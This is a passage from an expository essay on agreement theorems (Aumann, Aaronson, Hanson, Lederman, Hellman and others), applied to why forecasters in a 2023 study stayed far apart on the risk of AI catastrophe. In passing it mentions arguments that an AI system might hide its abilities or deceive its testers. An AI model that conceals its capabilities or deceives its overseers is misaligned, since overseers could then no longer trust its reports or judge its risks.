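The median concerned participant in the 2023 study spent 31 hours on it, enough time to send 1,000 messages at about one every two minutes. Two people who met the theorem's conditions could therefore have come within 10 points of each other, with 90 per cent probability, which would have halved the gap between the medians. For agreement within 1 point, the basic bound is 100,000 messages, or almost one a second, so it does not assure that they would get that close in the time. But the bound is only an upper limit, and even Aaronson's deliberately awkward example needed far fewer messages.

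The participants mostly exchanged arguments and only occasionally revised their estimates. So one could argue that the procedure had hardly begun, and that the groups would have agreed if they had kept going.

A shortage of time is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because the estimates barely moved. In the theorem, a disagreement usually lasts only because each message creates a new disagreement, as in the coin example, where someone's estimate jumps by 2ε every time the other person speaks. During an unfinished conversation between people who share a prior, their estimates should make many large changes in unpredictable directions and often overtake each other. Long standoffs like the one Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed are possible but improbable.

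Aaronson suggested that mathematicians come closest to the pattern in the theorem. Two of them may argue furiously at a blackboard, then argue just as furiously five minutes later with their positions reversed. In political arguments, the best outcome is usually that each side slowly concedes a few points. The 2023 debates looked much more like political arguments.

Human arguments carry more information than the messages in the theorem. An explanation of what happened to the species that early humans met, or of why a dangerous AI system might hide its abilities, conveys far more than "high" or "low". If the listener can use that information, people should need fewer messages than Aaronson's bound allows. But an estimate counts as a message in his sense only if the listener can use it as evidence of what the speaker has observed, and a hundred hours of conversation may contain very few messages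 of that kind.

If Alice and Bob are still far apart after a long argument, they should look at how their estimates have changed before deciding whether to keep talking. Large swings in both directions are a reason to continue. If their estimates have hardly moved, another month of the same conversation will probably not help, and they should find out why they learn so little from each other.

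## What reasoners with limited computing power can agree on

Alice and Bob may have time to exchange a thousand messages and still be unable to work out what to send. In Aumann's model, people update an estimate by weighing every state they consider possible. If n yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 2ⁿ states, so ten facts give 1,024. Aaronson's example has 10,000 facts, about as much information as half a page of text, and the number of states has more than 3,000 digits. Conversation makes the task harder, because Bob must also work out what Alice would have said in each state. Perhaps honest people disagree because nobody can do these calculations.

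### Imitating perfect reasoners

Aaronson asked whether Alice and Bob could use random samples of states instead. A poll's accuracy depends much more on the size of the sample than on the size of the country. Similarly, a sample of 1,000 states will usually bring Alice within about 3 percentage points of her exact estimate, however many states there are.

He assumed that Alice and Bob each have two abilities, or "subroutines":

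- Evaluating a state: given any state, they can work out the probability of the event in it.
- Drawing a state: given anything that Alice might know, they can pick a random state that fits it, with the probabilities the prior implies. They can do the same for anything that Bob might know.

Aaronson argues that without these abilities, Alice and Bob could hardly form an estimate even before they started talking. He finds it debatable to assume that Alice can draw states from Bob's point of view as well as her own. But he answers that the theorem already assumes they know each other's information partitions, and that people do something similar whenever they try to guess what someone else is thinking.

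Sampling creates a problem when Alice's estimate is close to the cutoff between two messages. Suppose she should say "high" if her estimate is above 50 per cent and "low" otherwise, and her exact estimate is 50.0001 per cent. A perfect reasoner would always say "high", but Alice's sample will put her below 50 per cent almost half the time. She will then say "low", and Bob will rule out the true state. She would need hundreds of billions of samples to say "high" reliably, and even more if her exact estimate were closer to 50 per cent.

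In Aaronson's solution, both of them add a little random noise to the numbers they announce, even if they are perfect reasoners. For ε = 0.1, Alice shifts her estimate by a random amount up to about a quarter of a percentage point, with small shifts more likely than large ones. A perfect reasoner at 50.0001 per cent and a sampler at 49.99 per cent will then announce almost the same numbers with almost the same probabilities, so small sampling errors barely affect the announcements. Even with the noise, Alice and Bob agree within ε with probability 1 − δ after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

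To interpret Bob's messages, Alice prepares a tree of samples before the conversation:

1. She draws K states that fit what she knows.
2. For each of them, she considers what Bob would know in that state, and draws K states that fit his knowledge.
3. For each of those, she considers what she would know, and draws K more. She continues until the tree has one level for every message they will exchange.

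When Bob announces a number, Alice uses the lower levels of the tree to estimate how likely he would have been to announce it in each of her K states. She gives more weight to the states where it was more likely, and her new estimate is the weighted average.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the samplers reason well, so Aaronson proposed a test. He imagined a referee with unlimited computing power who sees the true state and the whole transcript, then guesses whether perfect reasoners or samplers produced the transcript. If K is large enough, the referee can do almost no better than chance. Aaronson compares this with Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking. Bob sees less than the referee, so he can't tell whether Alice is a perfect reasoner either, and his beliefs about her computing power make almost no difference to the conversation.

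### What the imitation costs

The number of times Alice and Bob must use their subroutines does not depend on n. However, it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). It is roughly

exp(8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²)),

where ζ is the largest advantage over guessing that we allow the referee. When ε and δ are both 0.1, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion and the whole exponent is about 69 billion, so the number of uses has about 30 billion digits. It would be cheaper to weigh every state one by one, unless it took more than about 100 billion yes-or-no facts to describe the world.

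Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure is impractical but gives two reasons for hope. First, computer scientists often improve greatly on the first efficient method for a problem, and he conjectures that the exponent could shrink to the order of 1/(δε²). For ε = δ = 0.1 that is still 1,000, and e^1,000 has more than 400 digits. Second, people can probably imagine situations that fit what they have just heard, which would save most of the work. Alice can draw only states that fit what she knew at the start, and almost none of them will fit a long conversation.

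He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. He shows that the amount of computation required need not grow with the size of the world, but his figures give no reason to think that real people could do that much. They don't rule out agreement either, because a procedure that requires less computation may exist.

It is doubtful that people arguing about AI risk have even the subroutines. If a state includes whether the catastrophe happens, evaluating it is trivial, but drawing states then requires imagining possible futures with the right frequencies. Anyone who could do that would already have a good forecast.

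### Disagreements about average error

Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, modeled people who can make almost any mistake in their calculations. A "Bayesian wannabe" is someone who would like to reason perfectly but lacks the computing power. Their estimate equals the one a perfect reasoner would give with the same information, plus an error that may differ from one state of the world to another.

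People with limited computing power can disagree about a pure calculation. Hanson's *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the theorem, gives the example of two people who agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold but disagree about what the coin is worth because they use different approximations of π. No evidence about the coin would help them, because π is the same in every possible state of the world.

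Hanson proved that if wannabes with a common prior accept a few easy consistency checks, every open disagreement between them involves a disagreement of this kind. The main checks are:

- Each person expects their own errors to average zero. Anyone who thought their estimates were 5 points too high on average could simply lower them by 5.
- At least one of them sees what this implies about the other person's errors.

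In the simplest case, Alice and Bob have common knowledge that her estimate is higher than his. Let C be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them.

1. C is a union of Alice's cells, so the estimates she would give with perfect reasoning average P(E given C), as in Aumann's proof. The same is true of Bob.
2. The average of each person's actual estimates is therefore P(E given C) plus their average error.
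3. Subtracting one average from the other removes P(E given C). The average gap between their estimates equals the difference between their average errors.

For example, suppose C contains 100 equally likely states and the event happens in 30 of them. Alice's evidence narrows the states to one of two groups of 50, and Bob's narrows them to a group of 25 or a group of 75.

| Person and group | Exact estimate | Actual estimate | Error in points |
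|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, first 50 states | 20% | 45% | +25 |
| Alice, other 50 states | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| **Alice's average** | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Bob, 25 states | 60% | 35% | −25 |
| Bob, other 75 states | 20% | 15% | −5 |
| **Bob's average** | 30% | 20% | −10 |

Alice's estimate is higher than Bob's whichever groups they are in, by an average of 30 points. If Alice believes that her own errors average zero, she must believe that Bob's errors average −30 points. Bob believes that his errors average zero, so they disagree about his average error by 30 points, as much as they disagree about the event. In this example both are wrong.

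Alice learns from her private evidence which group she is in, but that evidence doesn't affect the averages, because they cover all 100 states. So she can't defend her view of Bob's average error by saying that she has seen something he hasn't, and they would have to settle any disagreement about it by calculation. In the full theorem, the conditions need to hold only approximately, and Alice and Bob may be mistaken about whether they disagree.

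To use this in a real dispute, Alice can write down how far off she thinks her own estimates and Bob's are, on average, in situations like the present one. The difference between those two numbers should match the gap between their current estimates. If her estimate is 20 points above his and she says that neither of them is biased, she has contradicted herself, unless they have different priors. In that case, P(E given C) differs between them and does not cancel out in step 3.

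Aaronson points out that Hanson gives no procedure by which Alice and Bob, if they agreed about all such calculations, would come to agree about the event. Hanson also leaves open whether it is irrational to disagree about a calculation. But Cowen and Hanson argue that another person's estimate is useful even if that person has no extra evidence. Everyone's estimate depends partly on their style of analysis, their assumptions and what they happen to have been thinking about. Someone who doesn't know which of these influences is most reliable should average over many of them, and asking Bob is one way for Alice to do so.

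### Replacing perfect reasoning with calibration

Nobody can compute an average error over all possible states, but we can measure people's errors on settled questions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces perfect reasoning with a condition that people can check. In its main example, a doctor and a machine-learning model predict whether patients have a disease. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns announcing probabilities until the two are within ε of each other. Then they learn whether the patient has the disease and move on to the next one.

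A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. Collina and colleagues require "conversation calibration", which also takes account of what the other party has just said. Among patients for whom the model opened with 60 per cent and the doctor replied with 40, the doctor meets the condition if 40 per cent have the disease. The doctor's number must also match the disease rate for every other pair of numbers and in every later round. A doctor who ignores useful predictions from the model will fail, for example because 55 per cent of those patients have the disease instead of 40.

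If both parties round to the nearest 10 per cent, each round has only 121 pairs of numbers to check. A perfect reasoner would also be calibrated for every possible sequence of announcements, but ten announcements can form about 26 billion sequences.

The condition is strong enough to produce agreement:

1. Take the cases in which one party says v and the other replies w. By calibration, the event happens in a fraction w of them.
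2. In these cases, the average squared error of w is lower than that of v by exactly (w − v)². When the model says 60 per cent and the doctor replies with 40, it falls from 0.28 to 0.24.
3. A reply that differs by more than ε therefore reduces the squared error by more than ε². If this happens in more than a fraction δ of all cases, the average over all cases falls by more than δε².
4. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

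Over a long enough series of cases, the doctor and the model therefore agree within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the cases. This is the same as Aaronson's bound on the number of messages, but it holds without a common prior or perfect reasoning. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and the improvement is larger when the conversation is longer.

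Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that meets the condition, regardless of the other party. No such method exists for the doctor, but the hospital can check the doctor's record. In another version, the two parties recommend treatments instead of announcing probabilities, and stop when, by each party's estimate, the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

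A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), connects agreement with what people would have learned by pooling their evidence. When two perfect reasoners with a common prior agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear prediction from their combined observations, which gives each observation a fixed weight and adds up the results. This holds whatever the prior is. In the earlier example of the two dice, no weighted sum of the rolls would do better than the 1/6 on which Alice and Bob agree.

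The guarantee for people who are merely calibrated holds only over a long series of cases. Only perfect reasoners with a common prior can apply it to a single conversation. This matters for AI risk because there is no series of settled cases to learn from. If 15 comparable situations had passed without a catastrophe, that would be evidence against someone who had given each a 20 per cent chance of one, because the probability of that record would be about 3.5 per cent on their estimate. But people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which situations are comparable.

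### Trust in long arguments

The concerned participants in the 2023 study tended to trust long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did, and a modest difference in trust can produce a very large difference in estimates. Suppose an argument for catastrophe needs all ten of its steps to hold, and neither Alice nor Bob can find a flaw in any of them. Alice thinks a step that looks sound to her is right 87 per cent of the time, and Bob thinks 50 per cent. If the steps are independent and there is no other route to catastrophe, Alice's estimate is 0.87¹⁰, or 25 per cent, and Bob's is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent. These match the two groups' median estimates at the start of the study, though no participant is known to have used the 87 and 50 per cent figures.

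This looks like the kind of disagreement Hanson describes. Both groups knew which of them gave the higher estimates. A concerned participant at 20 per cent who thinks their own method is unbiased must think the skeptics' method gives estimates about 20 points too low on average in situations like this one, and a skeptic must likewise think the concerned group's method gives estimates about 20 points too high. If they share a prior, private evidence about AI cannot justify this difference. They would do better to discuss how often arguments of this kind fail, and why.

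Nobody knows how reliable any method is for unprecedented events. A long argument may have been a poor guide in the past and a good one now, or the reverse. This uncertainty should bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Suppose a skeptic's own method gives 0.12 per cent, and they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the concerned group's method, which gives 20 per cent, is the right one to use. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1 per cent. A concerned participant who gives the skeptics' method the same chance should come down only to about 18 per cent.

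The skeptic can answer that 0.12 per cent already allows for the method being wrong. They can also say that 10 per cent is far too generous, because people have made many alarming arguments and a forecaster who gave each of them that much weight would constantly expect disaster. That is reasonable, but it is a claim about how often such arguments turn out to be right. Cowen and Hanson discuss a similar case, in which two witnesses to a speeding car don't know which of them has better eyesight, and argue that the witnesses should combine their information on that question too. Similarly, one person may know of many theoretical arguments that succeeded and another of many that failed. If they share a prior, exchanging estimates of how reliable such arguments are should lead them to agree on an estimate.

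A stronger version of the reply is that there may be no way to work out the average error. Two people who disagree about how far to trust long arguments on unprecedented events have no agreed calculation to carry out, as they would if they disagreed about a digit of π, and no settled cases to count. Each falls back on something like a general sense of how often the future differs sharply from the past, which may be part of their prior. If so, Hanson's theorem does not apply, because it assumes a common prior. It is very hard for an outsider to tell a difference in priors from an unresolved disagreement about a calculation.

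Alice and Bob can still test part of their disagreement. They could collect a few hundred questions that will be answered within a year or two and on which long theoretical arguments and past trends point to different answers. They would exchange estimates on each question, as the doctor and the model do, and then check how well calibrated each of them was. Alice should trust long arguments less if they do badly, and Bob should trust them more if they do well. If they come to agree on these questions but remain far apart on AI, they should ask each other why the record would not apply to an unprecedented event.

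## How sure each side must be that the other is honest and rational

Alice and Bob can share a prior, tell the truth and reason without mistakes, yet still disagree forever if Alice suspects that Bob might have made a mistake. Aumann's theorem requires their honesty and rationality to be common knowledge, and people who argue about AI can rarely be that sure of each other.

### Four hidden assumptions

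Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his short statement of the theorem leaves out. Alice and Bob must have common knowledge that:

- a particular prior is the one they share
- both update by conditioning on what they learn
- anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- both learn only true things.

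The usual arguments for these assumptions support only weaker ones. If rational people with the same evidence should have the same probabilities, then Alice and Bob should share a prior, but it doesn't follow that each knows the other's prior.

In one of Lederman's examples, about conditioning, there are six equally likely states, and Alice and Bob estimate the probability of the event {1, 6}. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. Bob reasons correctly in states 1 and 2. In the other four, he would wrongly give state 6 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4.

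| State | Alice's estimate | Correct estimate for Bob | Bob's actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The true state is 1, where both reason correctly. Each gives the same estimate in every state, so the two estimates are common knowledge, yet they differ. If Bob never made mistakes, Alice could infer from his 1/2 that the state was 1 or 2, and she would move to 1/2 herself. But she can't rule out state 3, where he would say 1/2 by mistake, so she learns nothing from his estimate even though he made no mistake.

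Two people can also keep disagreeing because one doubts what the other knows about him. In Lederman's example about priors, Alice and Bob roll a die that both consider fair, and each knows that the other does. But Bob isn't sure Alice knows that he considers it fair. For all he knows, she suspects that he would have treated the die as loaded towards five after a high roll. One of them gives an even number a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3, and neither can learn from the other. Lederman adds that such examples exist for any finite number of levels of "I know that you know which prior we share".

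Lederman weakens the third assumption by imagining a woman who looks at a rectangle from too far away to judge its size exactly. She can't tell it from slightly larger or smaller ones, so she doesn't know exactly which sizes she has ruled out. She and a man who sees nothing can then have common knowledge that she gives probability 1/2 to the size being in a certain set, while he gives it 5/8.

Lederman considers the fourth assumption perhaps the most natural to doubt. Suppose Bob is correctly certain of something, but Alice thinks he would be just as certain if it were false. She can then hear his answer any number of times without changing hers, even though neither of them believes anything false.

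Aaronson took his results on communication and computation as a reason to look for the source of disagreement in people's priors. Lederman objects that people who disagree openly may share a prior and lack only common knowledge of that prior or of each other's rationality. The objection is correct, but Lederman admits that the small examples about priors and conditioning feel artificial. In the table, Bob's mistake leads him to exactly the number he would reach by reasoning correctly from different evidence. If the mistake led him to 0.49 instead, Alice could tell the two cases apart. Real mistakes will usually hide only some of a person's evidence, so we also need to know how much disagreement a given amount of doubt allows.

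### When people are nearly sure

*Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone is at least that sure that everyone does, and so on without end. Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that if two people have a common prior and their estimates are common p-belief, the estimates differ by at most 2(1 − p). *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) halved this limit to 1 − p.

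Neeman's proof adapts Aumann's. Common p-belief means that the true state lies in some event Z throughout which Alice and Bob each assign probability at least p to Z and at least p to their estimates being a and b. Let A be the set of all states in which Alice assigns probability at least p to Z, and let B be the corresponding set for Bob.

1. A is a union of Alice's cells, and her estimate is a in each of them, so P(E given A) = a. Similarly, P(E given B) = b.
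2. At least a fraction p of A lies inside B, and at least a fraction p of B lies inside A.
3. Let q be the probability of E in the overlap. The rest of A makes up at most 1 − p of it, and E could have any probability there. So a lies between pq and pq + (1 − p).
4. The same is true of b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − p.

Neeman also gave an example that reaches the limit. For p = 0.9, it has three states, with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and the event is that the state is 1 or 2. Alice can tell only whether the state is 3, and Bob only whether it is 1. In state 2, Alice is certain of the event and Bob gives it a probability of 90 per cent. Each is 90 per cent sure that the state is 2, so these estimates are common 0.9-belief.

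The proof also covers doubts about competence, if we require common p-belief that both people reason correctly and have these estimates. In Lederman's six-state example, Alice is two-thirds sure that Bob reasons correctly, so their estimates can differ by at most 1/3. They actually differ by 1/6. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends the theorem to several other ways of representing beliefs, so it does not depend on ordinary probabilities.

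In Rubinstein's game, a small chance of a lost message was enough to prevent coordination. Cowen and Hanson explain that small doubts affect estimates less, because an estimate is a weighted average of what someone would think if their doubts were justified and what they would think if not, whereas the best action can change abruptly. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, showed that games and agreement theorems need different versions of "almost common knowledge". Cowen and Hanson conclude that a small chance of dishonesty or misunderstanding can justify only a proportionately small disagreement, which is true when disagreement is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured as a ratio.

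Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) use two measures of doubt in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. The first, δ, applies to an event B that each person can almost recognise, with errors amounting to at most a fraction δ of B's probability. The second, ε, is the fraction of cases within B in which the estimates are not as described. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the estimates differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). When δ and ε are both 5 per cent, this limit is about 14 percentage points.

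Their theorem also applies when people know only the range in which each other's probability lies. If there is no doubt at all, the two ranges must overlap, so people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that one of them is above 10 per cent and the other below 1 per cent.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also consider people who keep exchanging estimates but hear them with random errors. If the variance of each error is at most ε, the average squared difference between their final estimates is at most 2√(ε × v), where v is the variance of what they are estimating. For an event with a prior probability of 10 per cent, v is 0.09, so errors of about one percentage point allow a typical difference of up to 7.7 points. The limit is loose because the proof uses only one hearing of each estimate. A constant bias does no harm if everyone knows about it. For example, if Bob is known to add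 5 points to his real estimate, Alice can subtract them.

Delays in communication justify disagreement even less. If nobody can be sure exactly when a message arrives, people never reach common knowledge in the usual sense. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, adjusted the definition to allow for this uncertainty and proved that people's estimates must still be equal.

### When the same words mean different things

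Alice and Bob may also each be unsure what the other means. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, give the example of a car whose colour has a wavelength of 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, which we can take as equally likely. Alice calls the car burgundy at 400 or 403, and Bob calls it burgundy at 403 or 405. The true wavelength is 403, so both see a burgundy car. Alice is therefore certain that the wavelength is below 404, while Bob gives that a probability of 1/2.

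If language is unambiguous, two people with a common prior who receive the same message will have the same estimates as long as each believes that both received it. Halpern and Kets proved that if language is ambiguous, each must also believe that the other believes this, and so on without end.

Aaronson answered this kind of objection in 2004, before Halpern and Kets wrote, by arguing that a common prior would also give everyone the same probabilities for each way of reading an ambiguous sentence. This reply works for the car example because Alice and Bob each know how the other uses the word, so the ambiguity just gives them different information partitions. When Alice says she is certain, Bob can rule out 405, where she would have called the car scarlet, and he becomes certain too.

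Another of Halpern and Kets's examples is harder to answer. A central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning", and two listeners are each sure that this is true in their own sense of the word. Exchanging estimates doesn't help, because both heard the same announcement and neither has private evidence to reveal. They also no longer have a common prior, because each rules out announcements that the other thinks possible. Aaronson is right that people with a common prior would have been equally unsure what the bank meant, but this makes ambiguity one way people come to have different priors.

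*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) showed that we can always redescribe a disagreement caused by ambiguity as one caused by different priors, but we can't always do the reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob have no evidence about a statement, and both are sure that Carol believes it exactly when it is true. Alice gives it a probability of 2/3 and Bob gives it 3/4. Ambiguity can't explain the difference, because they must also disagree about how likely Carol is to believe the statement, and "Carol believes it" means the same to both.

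People in a real dispute can test how much of their disagreement comes from wording by estimating how a judge they both accept would rule. The 2023 study did this in part with its panel of judges, and wording explained little of the gap. Ambiguity could still affect how people read the evidence, since two people who hear that an AI system "deceived" its testers may picture very different behaviour.

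### Two calculations on the 2023 medians

Suppose a skeptic at 0.12 per cent would adopt the concerned group's 20 per cent if they fully trusted the other side's honesty and reasoning. Let t be the probability they give to this trust being justified, and s their estimate if it isn't. Their overall estimate is then

t × 20% + (1 − t) × s.

Since s can't be below zero, an overall estimate of 0.12 per cent means that t is at most 0.12/20, or 0.6 per cent.

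Monderer and Samet's limit seems to permit far more trust than the 0.6 per cent maximum from the other calculation. At p = 0.9, or 90 per cent, it allows a gap of 2 × 0.1, or 20 points, which is just enough for the medians, which are 19.88 points apart. Neeman's limit allows only 10 points at p = 0.9, but it permits the gap between the medians if p is about 0.8.

The limits are so permissive because they allow for the worst case, in which Alice's doubts about Bob are justified in exactly the states where the catastrophe happens. Suppose that in 80 per cent of states, Bob has good evidence that the risk is 0.12 per cent, and says so. In the other 20 per cent, he knows the catastrophe is certain but lies and says 0.12 per cent. Alice can't tell whether he is lying, so her estimate is about 20 per cent. If Bob is honest, he knows that he is, so he can trust Alice completely and still keep his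 estimate, since hers is high only because she doubts him.

The first calculation assumed, as a simplification, that full trust would lead the skeptic to adopt the 20 per cent figure. That assumption fails in this example. It would be reasonable if the concerned participant had already taken the skeptic's view into account and did not suspect the skeptic of hiding something. It is much closer to a real dispute about AI than the worst case is, because hardly anybody thinks that skeptical forecasters secretly know a catastrophe is coming.

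The 0.6 per cent is also the skeptic's trust after hearing the other estimate. They may have started with much more, because a very surprising estimate is a reason to doubt the person who gives it. Suppose each listener expects a reliable person to give the other side's estimate as often as the averaging rule allows, which is 0.6 per cent of the time for the high estimate and 80 per cent for the low one. Suppose also that an unreliable person would give it half the time, whatever the truth. The table shows how each side should respond to the other's number, taken separately:

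| Trust before hearing the other estimate | Skeptic moves from 0.12% to | Concerned participant moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.36% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

A skeptic who starts with 10 per cent trust should barely change their estimate, and even one who starts with 50 per cent should stay well below 1 per cent. A concerned participant with 50 per cent trust should lower their estimate by more than half, because a reliable person would usually give a low estimate for a rare event. Distrust can therefore explain why the gap remained only if the concerned side also had considerable distrust, even though the 0.6 per cent makes the skeptics look more dismissive.

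### How much distrust can explain

Doubts about honesty probably explain little of the disagreement. The participants in the 2023 study defended their estimates in detail for eight weeks, which would be hard to do insincerely. Doubts about competence are a more plausible explanation, since the skeptics expected to learn much more from superforecasters' changes of mind than from alignment researchers'. The skeptics may trust people who reason as they do, but they would give the same answers if they thought that alignment researchers reasoned well from a different prior.

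Distrust can explain why two people don't move towards each other, but they must have had different evidence or priors to be far apart in the first place. After weeks of shared reading and argument, the participants had much of their evidence in common. Distrust is therefore a much better explanation for the small changes in their estimates than for the size of the gap between them.

To find out how much distrust matters, researchers could ask each participant for three numbers before revealing the other side's estimate: how likely the other side is to be honest, how likely it is to reason well about this subject, and what estimate the participant would give if they were sure of both. If a participant would still say 0.12 per cent when sure of both, distrust doesn't explain their estimate.

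An experiment would be stronger evidence. Researchers could show two groups of skeptics the same argument and estimate, attributed to a superforecaster in one group and an alignment researcher in the other, both real people who hold that view. If the skeptics change their estimates much more for the superforecaster, then who is speaking matters to them. Researchers could then show them the alignment researcher's record on settled questions. A good record should reduce doubts about competence but might leave a difference in priors in place, so this would help to tell the two apart. To test candour, researchers could compare people's public estimates with ones they give anonymously, with a reward for accuracy on questions that will soon be settled.

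## Whether differing starting beliefs can be justified

Conversation can clear up misunderstandings, and a good record can reduce distrust, but neither helps if Alice and Bob started from different priors. Cowen and Hanson reviewed how researchers have relaxed Aumann's assumptions and found that most of them can be weakened with little effect. The common prior is the exception. Some people think priors are rational only if everyone shares them, some think any prior is rational, and others fall in between, accepting some differences and rejecting others.

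Different priors may explain why two people disagree about AI risk, but that doesn't settle whether either person's prior is justified.

### Should only information separate rational people?

In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) finds two motives for Harsanyi's view that rational people's beliefs should differ only when their information does. One was that a common prior makes games with private information much easier to analyse. The other was his belief that a rational person can use only one set of probabilities in any given situation. Harsanyi proposed finding it with rules such as preferring simple hypotheses or treating possibilities alike.

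Rules that give every possibility the same starting probability don't always lead to one answer, because someone has to choose how to list the possibilities. If the list is "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI does not", catastrophe gets 1/2. If the list is "AI never becomes very capable", "AI becomes very capable and is safe" and "AI becomes very capable and causes a catastrophe", catastrophe gets 1/3.

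Economists also defend the common prior on practical grounds. If they allowed people to have any priors, they could explain any behaviour by picking suitable ones. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they don't have the same worry about tastes. The standard theory of rational choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both a person's tastes and their probabilities from their choices, yet economists let only the tastes vary freely. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant, so we needn't be equally free to vary both. This is a fair reply, since a forecast of rain can prove inaccurate but a liking for rain can't. But that doesn't mean the evidence so far settles what the forecast should be.

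Hédoin adds a problem for events that depend on what people do. Suppose there were correct rules for choosing a prior, and Alice used them to predict Bob's behaviour. His behaviour depends on his own beliefs, so the rules would work well for her only if he used them too, and she would need some reason to think he did. The same problem applies to part of AI risk, because it depends on what companies and governments expect of one another.

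### Whether priors mean anything

The economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), which distinguishes two ways to understand a prior. It may be what someone actually believed at an earlier time, in which case nothing in Savage's theory requires two people to have had the same prior. Or there may have been no earlier time, and the model only describes what people believe now, including what they believe about each other. The prior is then just notation, and it is unclear what we accept when we assume that people share one. The second reading fits AI risk better, because nobody ever assigned a probability to catastrophe before learning anything about the world.

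Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that people have a common prior if they update by the usual rule and those with the same information always assign the same probabilities. As Hédoin points out, the second condition restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will not persuade anyone who doubts that assumption.

Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, give a better answer, which refers only to present beliefs. Roughly, two people have a common prior if there is nothing they openly disagree about, where "nothing" includes their averages for any quantity as well as their probabilities for events. They illustrate this with an example of Gul's. Alice knows whether it is raining and Bob does not. Alice doesn't know whether Bob gives rain a probability of 40 or 50 per cent, and thinks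 the two equally likely whatever the weather. Now imagine a ticket that pays the following number of pence:

| | Bob gives rain 40% | Bob gives rain 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Alice knows the row, and in either row the ticket is worth 11 pence to her on average. Bob knows the column, and the ticket is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 pence to him in the first column and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 pence in the second. It is therefore common knowledge that Alice values the ticket at 11 pence and Bob values it at 12. She could sell it to him for 11.5 pence, and both would expect to gain. Neither person's probability of rain is common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not apply to those probabilities, but the different values they place on the ticket show that they have no common prior.

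Economists have proved that in any finite model, people lack a common prior exactly when someone could design a bet that they would all always expect to gain from. So the common prior assumption has a meaning even if there was never an earlier stage before people received their private information, but it is still hard to test. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, showed that no finite number of levels of "what I believe about what you believe" can reveal that priors differ, as long as everyone considers the same states possible. Two people who bet against each other on AI may have different priors, or each may think the other has missed something.

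### How much disagreement different priors allow

In *Almost common priors*, Hellman (2013) measures how much people's priors differ. For two people, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities their priors give to each state. This equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Several priors may fit a person's present beliefs, so Hellman uses the closest pair that fits Alice's and Bob's. If the distance between these two priors is δ, and Alice's and Bob's estimates are common knowledge, the estimates differ by at most δ.

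A short argument shows why. Let C again be the smallest event that is common knowledge, and consider only the states in it.

1. By the addition in Aumann's proof, any prior that fits Alice's beliefs gives E her estimate, a.
2. Any prior that fits Bob's beliefs gives E his estimate, b.
3. The closest pair of priors differ by at most δ on any event, including E. So a and b differ by at most δ.

Alice and Bob's original beliefs may not matter. In Hellman's example, there are eight states. Alice starts by giving the first six a probability of 1/9 each and the last two 1/6 each. Bob gives the first four 1/16 each and the last four 3/16 each. They disagree by 19 points about whether the state is among the first four. Alice then learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and Bob learns whether it is among the first four or the last four. Whatever they learn, each now treats the remaining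 states as equally likely, just as if both had started with 1/8 for every state. Their beliefs now fit a common prior, so they cannot openly disagree about anything.

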